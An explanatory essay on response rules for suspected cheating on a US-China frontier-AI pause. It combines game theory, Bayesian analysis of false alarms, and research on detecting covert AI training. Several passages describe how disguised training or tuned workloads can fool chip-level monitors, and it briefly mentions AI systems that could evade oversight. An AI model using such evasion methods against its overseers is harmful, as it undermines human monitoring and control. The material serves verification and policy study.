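# Graduated and All-or-Nothing Responses to Suspected Cheating on an AI Pause

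## What an AI pause is and what a response rule has to decide

A reciprocal AI pause is an arrangement in which two rival powers, here the United States and China, each halt frontier AI development on condition that the other does too. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Cheating on the pause, which game theorists call "defection", means continuing the forbidden development, in secret or openly. Neither government would take the other's word that it was complying, so each would watch for signs of cheating and would do well to decide beforehand how to respond to them. A response rule is a policy that specifies what a party does after an alarm, how long the response lasts, and what ends it. An alarm is evidence strong enough that a party's own rule requires it to treat the other as a suspected cheat.

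It is not settled exactly what a pause would stop, but presumably the models people already use would keep running and work on stronger ones would halt. Two recent steps by the AI company Anthropic show which activities matter. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, and that it would from then on wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A pause between states would have to cover both training runs and the use of AI to do AI research. Anthropic took its steps alone, though, and can reverse them when it likes.

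Much of the discussion in 2026 has been about "pacing the frontier", a looser idea than a pause. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts at pacing. The letter left the mechanism open, as the think tank report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the US and Chinese governments agree on early warning indicators, such as a fast-growing share of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in computing use. If the indicators showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified development steps would slow down or stop. These limits would apply only at such moments, not permanently. While they applied, each side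 would still have to decide how to respond to signs that the other was breaking them.

Governments would sign the agreement, but companies train the models, so each government would also have to restrain its own companies. The Center for American Progress recounts that the Trump administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to accept a controlled release of another model. Halting training inside a company's own data centers would go further than these limits on release, and a foreign rival would find it much harder to observe. Before the talks of September 2026, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove that any rules work equally well against American companies. A response rule therefore has to cover cases in which a government means to comply but one of its companies does not.

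### Where matters stand in December 2026

No reciprocal pause exists. On September 8 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, publicly dismissed the idea: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

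The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

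None of this holds back AI development on either side. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) observes that the dialogue and the channel have no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to try to avoid misunderstandings. The channel is for warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, not for accusations of cheating. Even for those warnings, the public statements leave open who would staff the line and what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out shortly before the Shenzhen meeting in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two powers have agreed on a way to send an alert but have published no response rule.

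### Why each side would want a pause and want to cheat on it

Both governments have reasons to prefer joint restraint to a race. Wagman argues that neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight or help cause a biological or cyber catastrophe. Beijing has a further motive, according to the Center for American Progress, because the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in power and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten that. The party probably also thinks such an AI is more likely to come from an American company in a hurry than from a Chinese one. This is an outside guess at Beijing's thinking, but it doesn't assume goodwill on Beijing's part.

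Both also have a reason to cheat. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), and Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins." A government that believes this will see a secret lead as the best outcome and pausing while the other develops AI as the worst.

Game theorists know this pattern as the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. A running example with made-up numbers will make it possible to compare response rules. Suppose the two sides review each other's conduct every quarter, and each quarter brings them these payoffs, with the American one first:

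| | China pauses | China develops |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US develops** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single quarter considered alone, the United States does better by developing whatever China does: it gets 5 instead of 3 if China pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if China develops. China can reason the same way, so both develop and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

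Repetition changes the result because each side can respond later to the other's cheating. The example counts a payoff one quarter from now at 0.9 of its present value, a payoff two quarters from now at 0.81, and so on. This discount factor covers both impatience and the chance that the pause ends for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a change of government. If it covered only that chance, the pause would last ten quarters on average. A pause that both sides keep is then worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30, to each side, while an endless race is worth 10.

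Suppose that cheating is always detected at the next review, and that the other side responds by resuming development permanently. The cheat gets 5 once and then 1 per quarter, for a total value of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Keeping the pause is worth 30, so cheating leaves a side worse off. This deterrent works even if neither side trusts the other. Wagman describes the aim similarly, as making cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance becomes the rational choice.

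The result depends on the discount factor, however. At 0.5 instead of 0.9, keeping the pause and cheating are both worth 6, and below 0.5 cheating is worth more. A government would use such a low discount factor if it expected the race to be decided within a few months. If a secret advance could decide the race so that no later response mattered, the repeated game would be the wrong model.

The real situation may not be a prisoner's dilemma. Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also holding back. In a single round of the game above, even complete confidence would not be enough, because a government still gets more by developing when its rival has paused. Confidence is enough if developing alone is worth less than a joint pause, say 2 instead of 5, because the lone developer might lose control of its AI. Game theorists call this a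 stag hunt. Neither side is tempted to cheat if the other complies, so a pause breaks down only if one side fears that the other won't.

The Center for American Progress offers a hopeful reading of Bessent's remark, in which Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation, and a less hopeful one, in which it would change nothing. The first reading amounts to a stag hunt and the second to a prisoner's dilemma played once. The running example keeps the 5 because that is the harder case for deterrence. If the truth is closer to a stag hunt, deterrence matters less and false alarms make up most of the problem.

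The example also oversimplifies by giving both sides the same payoffs. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own range of AI chips. If he is right, a pause would require the United States to give up a lead it could otherwise extend, while China, if it cheated, would first have to catch up. The two would then have different incentives to cheat, and a rule strict enough to deter one might be needlessly strict for the other.

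### Four choices in every response rule

Whoever writes a response rule has to make four choices.

A response rule first has to set how much evidence triggers a response. A government could act on a satellite image of an unexplained data center, or it could wait for proof that would convince third parties. Requiring less evidence raises the detection rate, which is the chance of an alarm about a cheating party in one review period. But it also raises the false alarm rate, which is the same chance for a party that complies.

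A response rule also has to decide how large the response should be. In the running example, a side either pauses or develops, so full development is the largest response. Real governments can take smaller steps, such as restarting one training run, or larger ones, up to attacking the other side's computers.

The rule must also set how long the response lasts, from one quarter to forever, and what restores the pause: the end of a set term, a clean review, an inspection, or a new negotiation. Drafters can easily overlook this last choice, but a response without an agreed end can become permanent even if neither side wanted that.

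The main rules differ on these four scales as follows.

| Rule | Evidence that triggers it | Size | Length | What restores the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | First alarm | Full development | For good | Nothing |
| Fixed-length suspension | One alarm | Full development | A set number of quarters | The end of the term |
| Tit-for-tat | The other side appeared to develop last quarter | Full development | One quarter at a time | A quarter in which the other appears to pause |
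| Tit-for-tat with generosity | The same, but a set share of alarms goes unanswered | Full development | One quarter at a time | The same |
| Ending or suspending the treaty for material breach | A serious unlawful violation | Release from all or part of the treaty | For good, or while the suspension lasts | A new treaty, or an end to the suspension |
| Proportional countermeasures | An unlawful act by the other side | In proportion to the injury | Until the violator complies | Renewed compliance |
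| Threat of destruction | Evidence that the other has broken the deal | Loss of the violator's AI computing capacity | Until the violator rebuilds | No built-in route |

Grim trigger and the threat of destruction are all-or-nothing rules because they go straight to the full response. Graduated rules match the size or length of the response to the violation or to the strength of the evidence. The two rows on treaty breach and countermeasures come from international law, which permits a wronged state to respond within limits. The state still has to decide, preferably in advance, what it will do within those limits.

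A harsher rule deters cheating better but does more damage after a false alarm, and in the running example both effects come from the same loss. When both sides resume development, each drops from 3 points per quarter to 1. Under grim trigger, this loss of 2 per quarter continues forever, for a discounted total of 20 counted from the first quarter of the race. For a government thinking of cheating, that loss is one quarter away, so it weighs 0.9 × 20 = 18 against the 2 extra points it would gain now. If cheating is always detected, this is a very strong deterrent. But after a single false alarm, two governments that have both complied also lose 20 points each, two-thirds of what the pause was worth to them.

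With a suspension of one quarter, each side loses only 2 points from a false alarm. But a side considering cheating would gain 2 points and face a penalty of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it cheats even though it is certain to be caught.

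## What an alarm proves: detection rates, false alarms and prior odds

These calculations assume that cheating always sets off an alarm at the next review. Real monitoring would miss some cheating and raise some false alarms about countries that were complying. From here on, each side in the running example has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% per quarter. Like the payoffs, these rates are made up. At these rates, a complying country would set off a false alarm once every 20 quarters on average, and a cheating country would have a 16% chance of going undetected for two quarters.

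### Where to set the evidence threshold

Suppose American analysts combine everything they learn about China in a quarter, from satellite images to informants' reports, into one suspicion score. The evidence is noisy, so the score varies even when China's conduct stays the same. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve whether China cheats or complies, and that they average about 1.9 standard deviations higher when it cheats. The two curves overlap, so whatever score the government picks as its evidence threshold, some compliant quarters will score above it and some cheating quarters below it.

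| Evidence threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Chance that an alarm is true, if 5% of quarters involve cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 81% | 22% |
| Middle | 5% | 60% | 39% |
| High | 2% | 44% | 54% |

To reduce both errors at once, a government needs better evidence, which pulls the two curves apart.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, describe the same choice for software that uses a chip's own readings to detect whether the chip is training a model. They expect a regulator hunting for covert training to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms. A cloud company would probably set it high to avoid flagging its customers' legitimate work.

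### How likely cheating is after an alarm

The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the strength of the evidence with the prior chance of cheating, meaning the chance the government gave it before the alarm:

chance of cheating after an alarm = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate)

With a prior of 5%, the probability that an alarm is true is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.0475), or about 39%. In 2,000 quarters, China would cheat in 100 and set off 60 alarms. It would comply in the other 1,900 and set off 95, so 60 of the 155 alarms would be true. Most alarms would be false because compliant quarters are nineteen times as common as cheating ones, while a cheating quarter is only twelve times as likely to raise an alarm.

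A second alarm greatly raises the chance of cheating if it is independent of the first. The prior odds of cheating are 1 to 19, and each independent alarm multiplies them by 12 (60% divided by 5%). One alarm makes the odds 12 to 19, and a second makes them 144 to 19, or a chance of about 88%. A quarter without an alarm is weaker evidence in the other direction, lowering the chance of cheating from 5% to about 2%.

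The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on the prior probability of cheating, which nobody can measure. An official who starts at 1% will put the chance of cheating at 11% after one alarm, while a colleague who starts at 30% will put it at 84%. They can agree on every fact about the monitoring and still disagree about what to do. Deterrence also changes the prior. If a response rule works well, cheating becomes rare and a larger share of the remaining alarms are false.

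Independence is also a strong assumption. If two agencies read the same satellite photograph or hear from the same informant, their two alarms amount to one. So do two alarms from a sensor with an unrepaired fault. Suppose that half of all false alarms recur in the next quarter because their cause is still there. The chance of two false alarms in a row is then 2.5% instead of 0.25%, and two alarms make cheating only 43% likely, hardly more than one alarm did. For a second alarm to add much evidence, a government has to get it from a different source, such as an inspection after a satellite image.

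The 60% detection rate could also fall if a cheat studies the sensors. If China learned enough about American monitoring to push the rate down to 20%, a single alarm would make cheating only 17% likely, and a quarter without an alarm would barely lower the 5%. Error rates measured on natural noise, such as earthquakes, can be a poor guide to error rates against an opponent who is trying to avoid detection.

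### Error rates for AI monitoring

Researchers have measured error rates for one part of detecting cheating, which is telling what a known chip is doing. The best results so far come from Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a chip for AI data centers, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted activity (running a finished AI model or sitting idle) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the stretches in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of the idle ones. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within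 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These rates look far better than 60% and 5%, but they describe seconds of work on one chip running a small model, not a country over three months. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would come to more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A verifier would have to wait until many chips raised the alarm together, and a test on a single chip can't show how often that would happen by accident. Kimpson also didn't test an operator who tunes the disguise to the detector. He did test an operator who runs some training while the verifier is recording the permitted work. The detector can then miss hidden training later without raising any alarm on permitted work, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the operator was complying.

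Other detectors do somewhat worse. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) also measured current and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were new to the detector. A hardened version caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises that Gargiulo tried. Rahman and Tajdari used only readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and power draw. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their detector recognized 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. With a 5% prior, an alarm at those rates would make training about 63% likely.

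Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the detector against them. The detector still averaged 92% accuracy on disguises it had not seen, but its accuracy on the hardest of them ranged from 43% to 87%. The approach also depends on hardware that stops the chip's owner from falsifying the readings.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that classifying a chip's activity from outside measurements such as power use would likely be difficult against a well-resourced state. The 2026 results are better than that judgment suggests, at least against disguises that the 2026 researchers devised themselves, but an intelligence service would have more time and a bigger budget for devising disguises.

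In another method, chip accounting, a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, the verifier checks samples of it, and the owner shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this method can raise false alarms. The verifier assumes that the chips run very efficiently, because a cheat could otherwise hide the extra work that efficient chips can do. An honest owner with less efficient software then can't account for all the work that its chips could have done. If the verifier assumes 50% of the theoretical maximum and the owner manages only 40%, a fifth of the expected work appears to be missing though nobody has cheated. The paper suggests more realistic estimates and technical help for the owner, but gives no measured rate for this error.

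There is less evidence about detecting hidden chips than about the known chips discussed above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. In the available sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips (the model before the H200), and missed all four sites below that. The big sites are recognizable by their large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a hotel, so a search sensitive enough to find it would also flag many ordinary buildings.

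Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its owner tried to hide it, though hiding 100,000 would be hard. They get a rough upper limit from sales. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret buildings.

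Limits on research would be even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Testing the ideas at full scale takes many more chips, which might expose the project. He lists 28 ways of checking, but he ranks them by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, without measured error rates. For detecting covert projects, he trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most. Even these may become less effective, because a project in which AI does the research needs fewer people who could reveal it.

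Combining methods that fail for different reasons is probably the best hope for a high detection rate with few false alarms. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors on their power supply, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If a power sensor and a whistleblower both point to the same building, this comes close to the two independent alarms in the example. But the layers would not be fully independent against a government that knew about all six and planned around them. Many of the devices also don't exist yet or haven't been stress-tested.

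American and Chinese researchers have begun to work on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (November 2026) set out three complementary approaches, which rely on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing.

No reciprocal pause has ever existed, so nobody has measured how often monitoring would detect a cheating power in a given quarter, or how often it would raise a false alarm about an honest one. The 60% and 5% figures are guesses that are useful for comparing response rules, but a government could not put them into a treaty.

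### Why better monitoring may not settle the argument

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this problem could grow as the sensors improve. He begins with the test ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. An inspection could clear up a doubtful signal, but it also gave the inspectors a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a scientist. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

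This is based on a model of arms control by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An agreement has to make each side's conduct transparent enough for the other to see that it is complying, but that access also reveals weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if the least transparency the watching side needs is below the most the watched side can accept. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why arms control is so rare. In the running example, suppose China would accept monitoring that catches cheating 60% of the time, but the United States insists on 80%, which would require detailed records from data centers that also do military work. Both might prefer a pause to a race and still fail to agree on one.

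Data centers fit this model well, since the same chips can be used for commercial, intelligence and military work. Daley adds that AI makes the analysis of monitoring data more powerful, so that even a record of chip use could reveal how fast a laboratory works or where its bottlenecks are. He expects a government that fears spying to hand over less data, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side who dislike the deal would then cite that doubt to demand more access, increasing the fear of spying. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that science can narrow the range of what counts as adequate but can't determine which standard to choose within it.

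Daley argues this from history, and his example is milder than a pause because it only requires each side to declare large training runs and let the other monitor them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful and argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Daley also wants such tools and calls for systems that let the inspected side check exactly what left the building, but he regards it as conjecture that they would work against a hostile state. Joint testing would help settle whether they would, and it could start before any treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

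### Two false alarms

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor, about magnitude 3.5, near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site, and early analysis placed the tremor close to it. The United States asked Russia for an explanation. The American press reported before the end of the month that officials suspected a nuclear test, but Russia said the tremor was an earthquake.

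Seismologists outside the government then analyzed recordings from more stations. They placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site, and found a smaller tremor about four hours later, which fits an earthquake better than a bomb. In early November the CIA announced that a panel of outside experts had concluded the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity at the site.

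The suspicion had seemed strong because two pieces of evidence supported it. But Russia was carrying out permitted experiments at Novaya Zemlya, so activity there was likely whether or not it was planning a nuclear test. Evidence that is about equally likely either way multiplies the odds by about one. The remaining evidence was a tremor whose location did not fit a nuclear test there well. Officials still took eleven weeks to clear up the suspicion, nearly a whole review period in the running example, even though the scientific data were good and many people outside government could check them.

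The other case took longer. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. In August 1998 the American press reported that intelligence agencies had found thousands of workers digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers away. Officials feared it would house a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. North Korea denied this and at first demanded $300 million to let Americans look. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on visits, and the United States promised food aid and help with growing potatoes.

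An American team inspected the site that May, nine months after the first reports, and found unfinished and mostly empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that they held no reactor or plutonium plant and were not well suited to housing either. The layout matters because North Korea had had plenty of time to remove equipment but could hardly have reshaped the tunnels. A second visit in 2000 found nothing new.

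Satellites had correctly shown that North Korea was digging, but learning why took evidence that only people inside the tunnels could supply. Their inspection cleared only Kumchang-ri, not the rest of the country. American intelligence later concluded that in those same years North Korea was secretly acquiring the means to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. Similarly, an inspector checking compliance with an AI pause who finds that a suspected warehouse is innocent would learn little about cheating elsewhere.

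### A violation that went unseen

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterward greatly expanded its biological weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that passed for a civilian drug and vaccine business. The convention had no inspections, and Western governments didn't grasp the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program existed.

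In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following year the United States publicly said it suspected a violation. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which does cause anthrax outbreaks, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Researchers could not work on the spot until the early 1990s, when they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A true alarm had passed for a false one for more than a decade because there was an innocent explanation and nobody could get in to check it.

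Writers at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, regard missed cheating of this sort as a greater danger than false alarms. In their view, a false alarm causes some friction or, at worst, ends a deal, whereas a missed violation lets the cheater pull ahead while the other side keeps complying and believes itself safe. The danger may be greater with AI than it was with biological weapons. The Soviet program never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, but a secret lead in AI might. How much time the other side would have to respond is a separate question.

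In the example, a single alarm makes cheating 39% likely. If missing a violation is as bad as responding to a false alarm, a government should respond only once cheating is more than 50% likely, so it should wait for a second alarm. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, and one alarm is enough. Someone who shares the skeptics' fear of missed violations should therefore want a low threshold and a quick response.

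But the skeptics also believe that a determined cheat would rarely trip the sensors, which weakens their case for a harsh response. At a detection rate of 20%, a single alarm makes cheating only 17% likely, below even the skeptics' break-even point, and cheating raises no alarm in four out of five quarters. A harsher response rule can't do much about violations that nobody sees. If the skeptics are right about detection, their argument is more a reason not to sign a pause before inspectors can get into the buildings than a reason to respond harshly once one is in force. The Soviet case only partly supports them, since the convention had none of the monitoring that Baker and colleagues propose, and a large data center is harder to disguise than a vaccine plant. Their doubts are more convincing for a hidden site of 10,000 chips.

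## Resuming development for good or for a fixed time

Under both grim trigger and fixed-length suspension, the parties return to full development after an alarm. The two responses differ only in whether the pause later resumes, so comparing them shows both how long a response has to last to deter cheating and what harm the extra length does.

### Grim trigger with perfect evidence

When cheating always sets off an alarm and nothing else does, grim trigger deters cheating in the running example unless the discount factor is below 0.5. That limit follows from a general condition. With δ for the discount factor, keeping the pause is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), while cheating once and then racing forever is worth 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the pause has to be worth at least as much, so multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives:

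3 ≥ 5 × (1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is what a cheat gains in the first quarter, and the denominator is how much the cheat's payoff drops once the other side responds. With perfect evidence, nobody has to carry out the threat, so making the response permanent has no downside.

### Grim trigger with false alarms

Suppose each side has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and both sides see every alarm about either of them. Two complying countries then get through a review without an alarm 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. In the other 9.75% of reviews, a false alarm ends the pause for good. The pause therefore lasts about 10 quarterly reviews on average (1 ÷ 0.0975) and has about a 13% chance (0.9025²⁰) of surviving 20 reviews, or five years.

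Call the value of such a pause V. Each side gets 3 points this quarter. Next quarter it either still has the pause, worth V, or has an endless race, worth 10:

V = 3 + 0.9 × (0.9025 × V + 0.0975 × 10)

Solving for V gives 3.8775 ÷ 0.18775, or about 20.7. An unbroken pause is worth 30, so false alarms eliminate nearly half of the two sides' gain from not racing, even though neither ever cheats.

The rule still deters cheating. If China cheats for one quarter, the chance of an alarm rises from 9.75% to 62%, because the review raises no alarm only if the monitors miss China's cheating (40%) and raise no false alarm about the United States (95%). Cheating therefore adds 52.25 percentage points to the chance of losing the pause. That loss would lower China's payoff by 20.65 − 10 = 10.65 points, one quarter from now, so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.5225 × 10.65, or about 5.0 points. The gain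 from cheating is 2. Noise raises the lowest discount factor at which the rule works from 0.5 to about 0.7. But at a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is two and a half times as large as it needs to be, and both sides lose more than deterrence requires whenever an alarm is false.

### The shortest suspension that deters

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how to use a smaller penalty in a cartel, a group of firms that hold back output to keep the price high. Firms in their model can't see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a rival cheats by producing more, but also when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and if the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before holding back output again. In an AI pause, a monitoring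 report would take the place of the price, and the penalty would be to suspend the pause for a fixed time.

To find its value, it is easiest to count only what each side gets above the 1 point per quarter of a race. A quarter of pausing adds 2 such points and a quarter of suspension adds none. Let S be the total surplus of a pause in which every alarm leads to a suspension of n quarters. After a quiet review, the surplus next quarter is again S. After an alarm, the two sides have to wait n quarters for it, so it is worth 0.9ⁿ × S:

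S = 2 + 0.9 × (0.9025 × S + 0.0975 × 0.9ⁿ × S)

S = 2 ÷ (0.18775 − 0.08775 × 0.9ⁿ)

The pause is worth 10 + S, because the race would have been worth 10 anyway. Green and Porter derived the same formula for a cartel, with different numbers.

A suspension costs each side (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × S, the value lost by waiting. Cheating makes a suspension 52.25 percentage points more likely, so it carries this expected penalty:

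penalty = 0.9 × 0.5225 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × S

The rule deters if the penalty is at least 2, the gain from one quarter of cheating.

| Length of suspension | Value of the pause if both comply | Expected penalty for cheating | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 28.4 | 0.86 | No |
| 2 quarters | 27.1 | 1.53 | No |
| 3 quarters | 26.2 | 2.06 | Yes |
| 4 quarters | 25.4 | 2.48 | Yes |
| 8 quarters | 23.3 | 3.57 | Yes |
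| For good | 20.7 | 5.01 | Yes |

The shortest suspension that deters cheating lasts three quarters, and it makes the pause worth 26.2, compared with 20.7 under grim trigger. The higher values in the first two rows are unattainable because a side that expected such a short suspension would cheat.

A suspension of three quarters leaves very little margin, though, because it would no longer deter cheating if the detection rate fell below about 58%. At 40%, the suspension would have to last seven quarters, and the pause would be worth 23.7. Below about 27%, with false alarms still at 5%, even grim trigger would fail, so no suspension of any length would deter cheating. If false alarms doubled to 10% instead, the suspension would have to last six quarters and the pause would be worth only 21.1, hardly more than under grim trigger with the better monitoring.

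### Why the two sides must suspend a pause that nobody has broken

In this model, nobody ever cheats, because each side can work out that the penalty exceeds the gain. Each also knows that the other can work this out, so both know that any alarm is false. By Bayes' theorem, if the prior probability of cheating is zero, no alarm can raise it. The rule still requires both sides to race for three quarters after an alarm.

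Green and Porter ask why firms with a perfect record of compliance don't ignore a low price, and answer that ignoring it would remove the firms' reason to comply. Similarly, if China knew that the United States would excuse any alarm it thought was false, China could cheat, set off an alarm and go unpunished. The expected penalty would drop to zero while the gain stayed at 2. Both sides therefore accept suspensions, regardless of guilt, to keep cheating unprofitable.

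Both sides also have to believe beforehand that the suspension will come, because a government that doubts it will be tempted to cheat. Carrying it out would be hard for politicians. An American president would have to restart frontier training to punish a country that his own advisers believed innocent, and then stop again on a fixed date.

The model also depends on both governments seeing the same alarm, as firms in a market see the same price. If only Washington knew of the alarm, Beijing would see American companies training new AI models and might mistake this for cheating. A secret informant's report would therefore be a poor trigger unless the government that had it was willing to disclose at least that an alarm had occurred.

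### Stricter evidence, longer reviews and one-sided responses

So far only the length of the response has varied, while the alarm has stayed the same. Later theorists let players choose more of the rule, and some of their results favor harsher responses.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that the best rule that treats all firms alike needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. After each price, the firms either cooperate or switch to the harsh level, with no milder steps in between. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, built on this theory to show that in a noisy prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger gives the best payoff of any rule that treats both players alike, provided the players can choose any evidence threshold.

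The bell curves in the running example show how this is consistent with the table. Suppose both governments raise the threshold to 3.1 standard deviations above the average score of a complying country. The false alarm rate falls to about 0.1%, so a false alarm about either side would occur about once every 130 years. The detection rate falls to 11.5%, but this is still just enough to deter cheating because losing the pause forever is such a large loss. The pause is then worth 29.7, compared with 26.2 under the three-quarter suspension.

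Building a treaty on that number would be reckless. It depends on the exact shape of the far end of the bell curve, where a government would have almost no data, and on deterrence never failing. If China did cheat, through misjudgment or because one of its companies did, the cheating would go on for almost nine quarters on average before an alarm. That delay doesn't matter in the model, where no one cheats, but in an AI race two years of undetected development could matter more than anything else in the calculation.

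Governments could also cut false alarms by judging several reviews together. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, found that when monitoring is noisy and players are patient enough, faster reporting makes cooperation harder. With slower reporting, players can wait for a run of bad signals before they respond. Suppose the two sides review the monitoring record only every second quarter and suspend the pause only if the record contains at least two alarms. At a discount factor of 0.9 this fails, because a cheat who develops for one quarter would rarely set off a response. At 0.95 it can work. An unbroken pause is then worth 60, and a pause that is suspended for three quarters after every alarm is worth 51.6. Pooling two quarters raises this to 56.1, but each suspension has to last 34 quarters.

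Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested a related idea in the laboratory by varying how long players had to wait before they could change their output. Being able to react quickly normally helps people collude, but in the experiment this advantage disappeared when price information was noisy. This is a reason for a government not to respond within days of an alarm merely because it can. But a longer review also gives a cheat more time, and the resulting harm, though small for a cartel, might be very large for an AI pause.

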